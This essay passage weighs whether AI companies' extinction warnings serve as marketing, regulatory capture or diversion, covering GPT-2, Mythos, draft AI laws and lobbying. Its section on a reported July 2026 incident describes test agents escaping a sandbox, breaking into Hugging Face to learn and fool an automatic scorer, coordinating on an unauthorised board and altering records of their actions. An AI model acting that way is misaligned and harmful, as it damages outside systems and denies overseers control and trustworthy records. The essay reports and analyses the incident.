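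Warnings about jobs fit this pattern much better than warnings about extinction. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, gives two examples in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and in February Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months. An employer could take either statement to mean that rivals will soon have much cheaper labour. Olson contrasts these predictions with a survey of 6,000 American and European executives, in which 90% of businesses had seen no effect of AI on employment over three years. The survey is a reason to doubt the predictions but does not refute them, since it covers the past. Noble's history shows that this kind of fear has sold machines before, but not whether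 it is selling AI now.

Olson also suggests that admitting a flaw makes a seller seem honest. Psychologists call a message two-sided if it includes points against its own case. In 1945 Carl Hovland and his colleagues played American soldiers a talk arguing that the war with Japan would last at least two more years. Some soldiers heard only the arguments for a long war, while others also heard the arguments for a short one. The two-sided version worked better on men who had disagreed at the start and on those with more schooling, but worse on men who already agreed.

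When Daniel O'Keefe pooled many such experiments in 1999, he found that raising an objection helps to persuade people only if the speaker then answers it. Advertisements that left the objection unanswered seemed more credible but were no more persuasive. A seller who says that a product is slow but thorough has admitted a small flaw and answered it, whereas a company whose head of alignment research says that it has no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence has left a very large one unanswered. On this evidence, frightening admissions may make a company seem more honest without making anyone keener to buy from it.

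Frightening stories also bring free publicity. AI companies publish "system cards" with their new models that describe how they tested them and what went wrong. No rule required them to start, and Quanta Magazine (2026) suggests that they do it because scary stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is an unsettling anecdote about GPT-4 that the historian Yuval Noah Harari retells. The story appears in nearly the same form in OpenAI's system card, which leaves out the prompts and other help that people gave the model. Such an omission makes a product look more capable than it was, and is better evidence of exaggeration than the fact that a company published something alarming. But profit-seeking companies don't usually publish bad news. One reader replied to Newport that oil companies in the 1970s knew of grave risks from their products and worked hard to hide them.

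Extinction warnings may make the most commercial sense as a pitch to investors, because shareholders buy a claim on what later models will earn, whereas customers buy what a model can do now. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering share offerings that could value them at a trillion dollars, and asks what besides the most powerful technology in history could justify such sums. But investors must also consider the chance that a government will stop the company from building that technology.

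### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Critics who say AI companies use fear as marketing often start with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released increasingly large versions over the following months and the full model in November. Olson writes that nothing happened afterwards, except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times (*‘Primarily a PR story’*) that the announcement began a messaging campaign that has continued ever since. He said the campaign explicitly presents the technology as dangerous and implies that it deserves large investments and special treatment from regulators.

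The timing gives this account some support. OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July. But OpenAI had no commercial product that year for the publicity to sell. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, as anxious to the point of paranoia during his years there, constantly insisting to colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. If this is accurate, at least one of the people behind OpenAI's caution was also urging it in private, where it could win no publicity. The lack of any disaster after November suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger, but a sincere person could make that mistake, and releasing a model in stages is a sensible way to find out how dangerous it is.

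Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws in a wide range of software, including operating systems and web browsers, and was too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let only selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, use the model, so that they could repair their software before others had access to one like it. Olson called Anthropic's evidence unsettling and admitted that nobody could judge the claims without seeing the model. She also noted that the announcement came with a slick video and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

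Anthropic had made one claim about what the model could do and another about what would happen if everyone had it. It had evidence for the first claim when it made the announcement. Olson reported in The Straits Times that the model had already found previously unknown flaws in several server operating systems, which might let an attacker shut systems down or take control of them. Inventing such flaws would be risky, because the companies that make the software can check whether they are real.

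The second claim is much harder to check, because Anthropic did not release the model in April and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had. Restricting the model cost Anthropic sales to everyone outside the programme, but it also gave some of the richest companies in the world a reason to want access, which may have made up for the lost sales. Either caution or commercial judgement could therefore explain the decision.

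### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. The models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI said on 21 July that the system was its own.

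OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Thickstun called it primarily a public-relations story. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of AI "going rogue" moved the blame from the company to the model, and that journalists on a deadline tend to repeat a press release's framing. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer told a security conference in August that the attack was a watershed moment for computer security.

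Two long reports followed on 26 August, a 37-page one from OpenAI and a 91-page one from METR and Redwood Research, non-profit groups that study AI risk. They changed the story in several ways:

- **Scale.** People had assumed that one or two agents were responsible. METR found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face, and that about 1,200 had exchanged some 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).
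- **Purpose.** Early accounts had the models stealing the answers to their test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they already had a way to produce answers without solving the exercises. Their main reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.
- **Oversight.** OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken in. On 17 July it even contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. It conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

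The reports also gave critics more reason to blame people. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) summarises an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. By this account, OpenAI's engineers saw a model exploiting a weakness in an internal system and let it continue. Townhall is a conservative site that objects to the calls for regulation that followed. Its account is second-hand, but it is compatible with OpenAI's, since the engineers could have noticed an early step without knowing where it led. The models also reached accounts on four other services. A Georgetown University researcher said in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* that in some of these cases the "front door was left open".

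Aisha Down, a Guardian journalist who has examined the industry's claims, goes further and says that many warnings about uncontrolled AI rest on a few incidents with "cherrypicked details". In a reader Q&A in Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, she says that the agents at Hugging Face were doing what they had been told to do, which was to pass a test. That is a fair description of their goal, but nobody had told them to attack another company or to alter the records of their own actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their behaviour misaligned with their assigned tasks.

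OpenAI did not invent the incident. The victim announced it first and published its own technical account, with evidence from its systems, almost a month before OpenAI's full report. A publicity stunt would be unlikely to include a week in which OpenAI did not know what its models had done. The advertising argument applies better to OpenAI's wording, since the company did not need to describe its models as state of the art while apologising for a failure.

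Much of the dramatic language came from outsiders. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, blames the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote of agent "civilizations", a conspiracy and agents that sacrificed themselves. Neither of the August reports mentions civilisations. Patel's account is criti-hype in Vinsel's original sense, because he was interpreting the incident, not selling the models. Olson objects that such language distracts from OpenAI's mistakes, including warning signs it had spotted months earlier. Higgins points out that nobody outside the company has fully examined those mistakes. METR's report covers only 7 to 13 July and does not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to improve them.

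### What a warning can cost a company

Alex Kantrowitz, founder of the newsletter Big Technology, replied directly to the advertising argument there in September 2026: "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." He granted that a warning of extinction might make a product sound too powerful to do without. But he wrote that politicians were using the same warnings to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations. He thought the warnings could hurt both companies' share offerings.

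A campaign that fails is still a campaign. Google, for example, withdrew a television advertisement in which its Gemini model helped to write a child's fan letter, because viewers disliked it so much (Mother Jones, 2026). Kantrowitz's reply is more persuasive about the people who spoke in September, because Coxon had already left Anthropic and Hubinger was giving a personal view. The advertising argument is much stronger for the Mythos video and OpenAI's July statement, which were official communications, than for a thread by a former employee.

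If fear were a reliable way to sell AI, more companies would probably use it. Anthropic has made extinction a theme of its public statements, but Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have not. Scott Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. But fear may not be equally useful to every company. A company that presents itself as the responsible one gains more from talking about danger than one that gives its models away.

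The timing of the warnings does not settle whether they are marketing either. Amodei published a very hopeful essay about AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, while Anthropic was raising money. A marketing plan based on fear would have called for something darker. But the Mythos announcement and the warnings of September 2026 came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

Company heads have sometimes played down the danger in front of their most important audiences. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that in 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he instead listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. He may have been adjusting his message to his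 listeners, which would not reflect well on him, but he did not use the occasion to promote AI as a threat to human survival.

Alexander's broader reply is that people with no AI to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. The survey is strong evidence that the companies did not make up the fear to sell their products, and some of their leaders had voiced it before they had companies. The companies could still exploit the fear to increase sales.

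Weiss-Blatt thinks some campaigners also make money from warnings, describing panic as "their product, their main career, and their source of income". That may be a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not support the argument that warnings sell AI, since a campaigner who raises money by calling for a ban is not promoting OpenAI's products.

### Evidence that would decide the question

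A company's public statements reveal little about why it made them. Better evidence would come from internal records, such as a marketing plan that recommends talking about danger, notes from sales calls in which staff bring up extinction, or presentations that use it to impress investors. Sales figures could show whether orders rise after a prominent warning, but companies often release new models or change prices in the same weeks. To isolate the warning's effect, researchers could show the same product to two groups of corporate buyers, give only one group the warning, and compare what each would pay.

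Merchant, Olson and Weiss-Blatt cite no evidence of this kind in their columns. They infer a motive from what the companies say in public and stand to gain. The companies' advertisements, which are public, do not use danger to sell the products. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, in advertisements offering help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. The companies evidently think reassurance works better on television viewers. Large corporate customers and investors hear other pitches, mostly in private.

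Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of one such private conversation. In 2017 Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, gave its executives a presentation on how a coalition of AI laboratories could avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how they could raise more money. By Hedley's account, the executive most interested in fundraising treated the danger as a distraction from it. This is one person's memory, and OpenAI was much smaller then and may have learned since that fear is useful. The subscribers who sued the leading AI companies in California over the talk of slowing down may be able to find out, if their lawsuit gets far enough to force the companies to hand over internal documents.

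## The view that warnings seek favourable rules or divert attention

A company can also profit if a frightened government makes rules that the company can meet and its rivals cannot. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or some firms in it, shape rules to their own advantage. Several critics accuse AI companies, especially Anthropic, of this. Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is doing now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers.

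The two accusations need different evidence, because regulatory capture would leave AI companies with more regulation than they have today, while diversion would spare them regulation that costs them money. A company might want both, for example through a law on rare catastrophes that does not restrict its everyday business.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how a rule can win support from groups with very different motives. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors one day a week. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists' reasons.

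The groups did not need to plot together, and the bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere or wrong about drink. Yandle's model is most useful for explaining the details of a rule. In the late 1970s, for example, US regulators made new coal-fired power stations install equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions might have cleaned the air for less money, but eastern mines, which produced high-sulphur coal, would have lost customers. Pollution justified a rule, and the mines' interests help to explain why regulators chose that one.

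The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while the bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if the government protected them as a cartel from start-ups and free AI models. He suspected that some apparent Baptists were bootleggers too, because universities and campaign groups paid them to raise fears about AI. Andreessen's own firm invests in start-ups that new rules might burden, so he also has a financial interest, in his case in having no rules.

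### David Sacks's charges against Anthropic

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said on a podcast in May 2025 that loss of control and widespread job loss were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic was hyping them far beyond the evidence and that he suspected an agenda. By October 2025 he was accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

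Amodei replied that month that Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to damage them. That is a good answer for start-ups that buy AI, but it does not cover the few that train their own large models and compete with Anthropic.

In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan, backed by Amodei and Hassabis, for a federal body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences, and predicted delays of years. Anthropic would have to wait for each new model to be tested, but it could keep selling its older models in the meantime. A new company waiting for tests on its only model would have nothing else to sell.

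When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that their two companies are the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down. He added that they already had commercial reasons to do so, since customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack would bring lawsuits. If they did not slow down, he wrote, everyone would know that they had only wanted favourable rules.

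Sacks's test is too simple because competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone, as employees argued in their July letter, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law was an obstacle, but five days later subscribers sued several of them over such an agreement. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model without waiting for a law, so it deserves some credit by that test.

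### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, go through them:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
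- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders get roughly the access that employees have.
- **A speed limit.** A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
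- **Pacing.** An agency sets safety and security standards for each level of capability and blocks models that reach a level without meeting its standards.

The plan goes well beyond Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says the plan targets companies at or near the frontier. A small firm that builds products on somebody else's model would have no obligations under such a law.

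The speed limit would most disadvantage the company with the best model, since that company would gain the most from using its model to build the next one. Hot Air reproduces one post on X saying that Amodei wants to slow his rivals so that Anthropic stays ahead, and another saying that he wants them to wait while Anthropic catches up. If critics see regulatory capture whether Anthropic is ahead or behind, the speed limit cannot have persuaded them.

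Criticism of the evaluators is stronger. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The magazine adds that Anthropic has hired another evaluator, Accenture, for $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason for the government to choose and pay the evaluators itself, though they do not show that any evaluation was dishonest. Amodei's plan would allow this, as well as private evaluators licensed by the government.

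Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries instead that the inspections might achieve very little. He writes that AI companies have already given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in another proposed framework. Under that framework, federal testers could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, which would suit a company that wanted the appearance of oversight.

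Anthropic's clearest commercial gain would come from measures that Amodei wants alongside the five principles. He asks for tighter controls on chip exports to China, blocks on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Hot Air says that Chinese models can be up to 30 times cheaper than American ones, so anything that holds them back helps Anthropic's sales. Amodei argues that the US can risk slowing down only if China cannot use the time to catch up, which could be true even if the measures also benefit Anthropic.

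Other parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company seeking favourable rules. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every regulation. He also wants federal law to set minimum standards, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas.

### Where the line falls

The capture argument depends heavily on which companies a rule covers. Suppose compliance costs any company $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $50 million. A rule that applied to both would protect the larger company, whatever its drafters intended.

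Lawmakers often decide which AI models a law covers by the number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs, used to train them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. It requires safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

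Under both laws, developers pay for their own compliance and do not need permission to release a model. Anthropic gains a little, because it had published a safety framework in 2023 and the laws require its rivals to do what it was already doing at its own expense. Start-ups below the thresholds also gain, because they can compete without these duties.

Anthropic's draft bill is harder to defend. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company had been quietly showing it to members of Congress. Sacks wrote that the bill treated any model above 10²⁵ operations as frontier and would "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He criticised the threshold again after Amodei's November essay, putting today's leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns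 Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10²⁵ operations cost roughly $14 million and 10²⁶ roughly $140 million. Many well-funded start-ups could spend $14 million, but very few could spend $140 million. Safety could justify the lower threshold, because training methods improve and a dangerous ability may later need much less computing. But a revenue test like California's would spare small firms the heaviest costs, and Anthropic has supported one before. If the draft has no such test, the low threshold, like the sulphur equipment, looks like a detail that safety alone does not explain.

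The draft's other terms are lenient to large companies. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the suspension. AI companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the findings.

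The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Those are the main subjects of the California and New York laws, and of an Illinois law that will require annual independent audits from 2028. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for the power to block models before a danger was imminent. He may have changed his mind, or Anthropic may have asked for less in private because it thought Congress would not pass more.

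The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. As amuseonx explains in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill's strictest duties apply only to companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

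| | Companies in scope | Outside checks | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | None required | Nobody |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | None required | Nobody |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Above 10²⁵ operations | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
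| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | At or near the frontier; no figure | Government or licensed private evaluators | A government agency |
| FRONTIER Act | Strictest duties above $5 billion revenue and $10 billion AI spending | Licensed organisations, which the largest companies must retain | The commerce secretary |

### What companies have lobbied for

American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. Letters, draft bills and leaks show that some companies warned of danger and then opposed laws meant to reduce it.

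In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Later that month he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but he soon withdrew the threat. He also signed the statement on extinction that month. In June *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high risk.

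SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is a clearer test. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although Altman and Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate such risks. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his company xAI.

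OpenAI and Google did not welcome SB 1047, which would have bound them and few start-ups. That counts against the theory that they were spreading fear in order to get regulated. It fits better with a narrower theory of regulatory capture, in which companies seek only rules that protect them from new competitors. SB 1047 offered little such protection, so they had nothing to gain from it. But the narrower theory doesn't easily explain OpenAI's lobbying in 2026. amuseonx reports that the company's lobbyists are backing parts of the FRONTIER Act, whose strictest duties would not apply to start-ups at all.

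People and companies in the AI industry have funded both sides of the dispute over AI regulation. Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen's firm funded a campaign group that set out to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

OpenAI's public position had changed by September 2026. The day after Coxon's resignation post, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published an essay calling for mandatory national rules and endorsing four California bills. Malone's *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* stresses Lehane's remark that the "policy window" was open and that OpenAI intended to use it. This is good evidence that OpenAI saw public fear as an opportunity, but it is little help in judging sincerity, because anyone who wants a law, for good reasons or bad, will push for it while people are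 paying attention.

The evidence supports a narrower accusation than Andreessen's or Sacks's. AI companies prefer rules they helped write, and they often prefer one federal law to several stricter state laws. There is much less evidence that they invented the danger to get those rules.

### When a rule suits a firm and is still justified

Malone compares the AI companies to Chicago's meatpackers. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* horrified readers with its account of how the packers made their meat, and within months Congress had passed an inspection law. The largest packers did not object, since they had supported federal inspection from 1891, when it reopened European markets that had restricted American meat on health grounds. They fought to have taxpayers pay for the inspectors, and won. Smaller packers had to meet the same requirements with less money.

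This is a good example of capture, but it does not show that uninspected meat was safe. People who ate meat needed inspection whether or not Armour and Swift profited from it. The sensible complaint in 1906 was about who paid and how hard the rules were on small firms, and Congress could have dealt with both without giving up inspection.

Legislators can treat Amodei's plan the same way. They could keep mandatory testing, raise the threshold, add a revenue test and pay the evaluators from public funds. If Anthropic resisted those changes, the argument that it is seeking regulatory capture would be much stronger. Some people with no stake in the company's profits want far stricter limits on AI than it does. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, which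 would hurt Anthropic more than anything Sacks has proposed.

### Diversion from present harms

Sociologist Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and linguist Emily Bender, who criticised AI companies' "unsubstantiated claims of power", say the warnings lead lawmakers away from the real problems. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They also describe contractors who label disturbing material, often for low pay, so that chatbots can avoid producing it.

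Hanna and Bender accuse companies of misdirecting regulators with research about imaginary scenarios. One of their examples is the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. Hanna and Bender call these promises toothless and say they hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. The promises were weak, but they also included research on bias, discrimination and privacy, so they are a poor example of extinction displacing other concerns.

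Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a more careful case in Undark in 2023. He knew many signatories of the statement on extinction and thought most of them were sincerely worried. But he argued that a company has to do much less about a distant threat than a present one. Reducing bias or pollution takes staff and money, whereas he expected action on extinction to amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. He accepted that society could in theory deal with both problems, but wrote that "money and attention are finite", and the signatories had asked for preventing extinction to be made a priority.

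Others in public life agreed. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates extreme risks, was partly a reply to that editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought catastrophic risks less likely than near-term ones and said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. The article adds that some immediate harms would be much more serious in poorer countries, and questions whether extinction should count as the most important risk.

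Calo's prediction about cheap remedies now looks wrong. A law that let the government halt the training of a model could cost a company far more than a workshop would. Calo also saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could get around people's efforts to contain it. That premise weakened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. The escape does not make extinction likely, but warnings of extinction are a diversion only if the distant danger deserves less attention than it gets. Someone who thinks extinction is a real and near danger could say that talk of bias diverts attention from it.

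### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

The diversion argument includes the testable psychological claim that people who read about extinction care less about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

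Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, or how much it would matter.

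On a five-point scale, the extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

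One result did favour the diversion argument. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. The larger June study did not reproduce this result and found a non-significant rise of 0.11. Participants in every group of that study thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction.

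*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as settling the matter and suggests that claims of distraction are generally false. The experiments are not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. They measured opinions after five headlines, which is very different from three years of news coverage. Participants could also give both dangers a high score, whereas a committee with time for one hearing or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose between them.

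Researchers could test whether warnings about extinction divert attention from other harms by counting hearings, bills, enforcement cases and research grants on each kind of harm, before and after extinction became a popular subject. This would be a better test than asking the public how worried it is, which cannot settle the question. But a fall in the share of hearings on discrimination would not prove harm if the total number of hearings had risen. Legislators can also address both subjects in one law, as the EU did in its AI Act, which covers hiring software and facial recognition as well as the risks of the largest models.

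The next US Congress may provide some evidence. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that she expected lawmakers to focus on national security and on AI that can hack banks and governments. She also thought there might be hope for a national data privacy law, which earlier Congresses had discussed but never passed.

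## The view that warners are sincere but mistaken

Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling", but he thinks Anthropic's staff believe what they say. Several other critics also accept that the warners are honest. They think intelligent people have talked themselves, or each other, into a fear that the facts do not support.

Anyone who argues that the warners are sincere but mistaken has to show that AI is less dangerous than they think, and also explain how people who work with it every day came to believe otherwise. Most critics concentrate on the explanation. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, assumes the warners are wrong. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he writes that the question is not whether they are right, "since they are not", but why they make such claims. He recalls earlier panics about famine and overpopulation,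 and suggests that nuclear weapons gave popular culture a template in which uncontrolled science threatens humanity. This may explain why stories of extinction attract an audience. But a true warning would attract the same audience, so the explanation doesn't help a reader judge whether the warning is false.

### Andrew Ng's list of incentives

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, has listed reasons why people exaggerate the danger. The list comes from a Halloween letter, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, which refers to the dispute over California's SB 1047:

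- Companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open models.
- Entrepreneurs can impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Frightening talk is a cheap way to get attention.
- A company can promise that its AI will be safe, unlike its rivals', and a legislator can promise to protect voters from a danger that other legislators ignore.
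- New rules create customers for businesses that help AI companies to comply. Ng accused a prominent backer of SB 1047 of this conflict of interest.

A liar could have any of these motives, but Ng has also seen honest people make mild statements about AI, get attention or praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. Once they have taken a public position, they feel obliged to stay consistent with it.

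Suppose a researcher gives one talk on biased hiring software and another on losing control of AI, and only the second leads to more invitations to speak. She accepts them, reads more to prepare, and meets other people who study the subject. After a year she knows many arguments for the danger and few against it, and she can truthfully say that she grew more worried as she learned more.

The same thing could happen to a researcher whose reassuring talks bring invitations from investors. Ng has his own interests: he runs a fund that backs AI start-ups, and he says openly that he strongly favours open-source AI. He also warns that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about what a policy would do.

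His account of escalation does not fit every famous warner. Alexander says Hinton has put the chance of disaster between 10% and 50%. After more than three years of public attention, Hinton still called a figure just above 10% reasonable.

### Philip Ball and the myth of genius

The science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect, after Coxon's resignation, that Silicon Valley companies had cultivated a myth of super-smart men who create things most people cannot understand. Politicians and journalists, who have little practice in questioning technologists, accepted it. Ball thinks the companies promoted the myth so well that they now seem to believe it themselves. The myth implies that AI, as the product of a special genius, must be extraordinarily powerful and therefore extraordinarily dangerous.

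Ball traces part of the mistake to the field's beginnings. Its founders in the 1950s treated chess as a good test of human-like intelligence, and some of them expected machines that think like people within a couple of decades. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, and that computer could only play chess. Ball thinks the industry still confuses intelligence with whatever machines can do and companies can sell.

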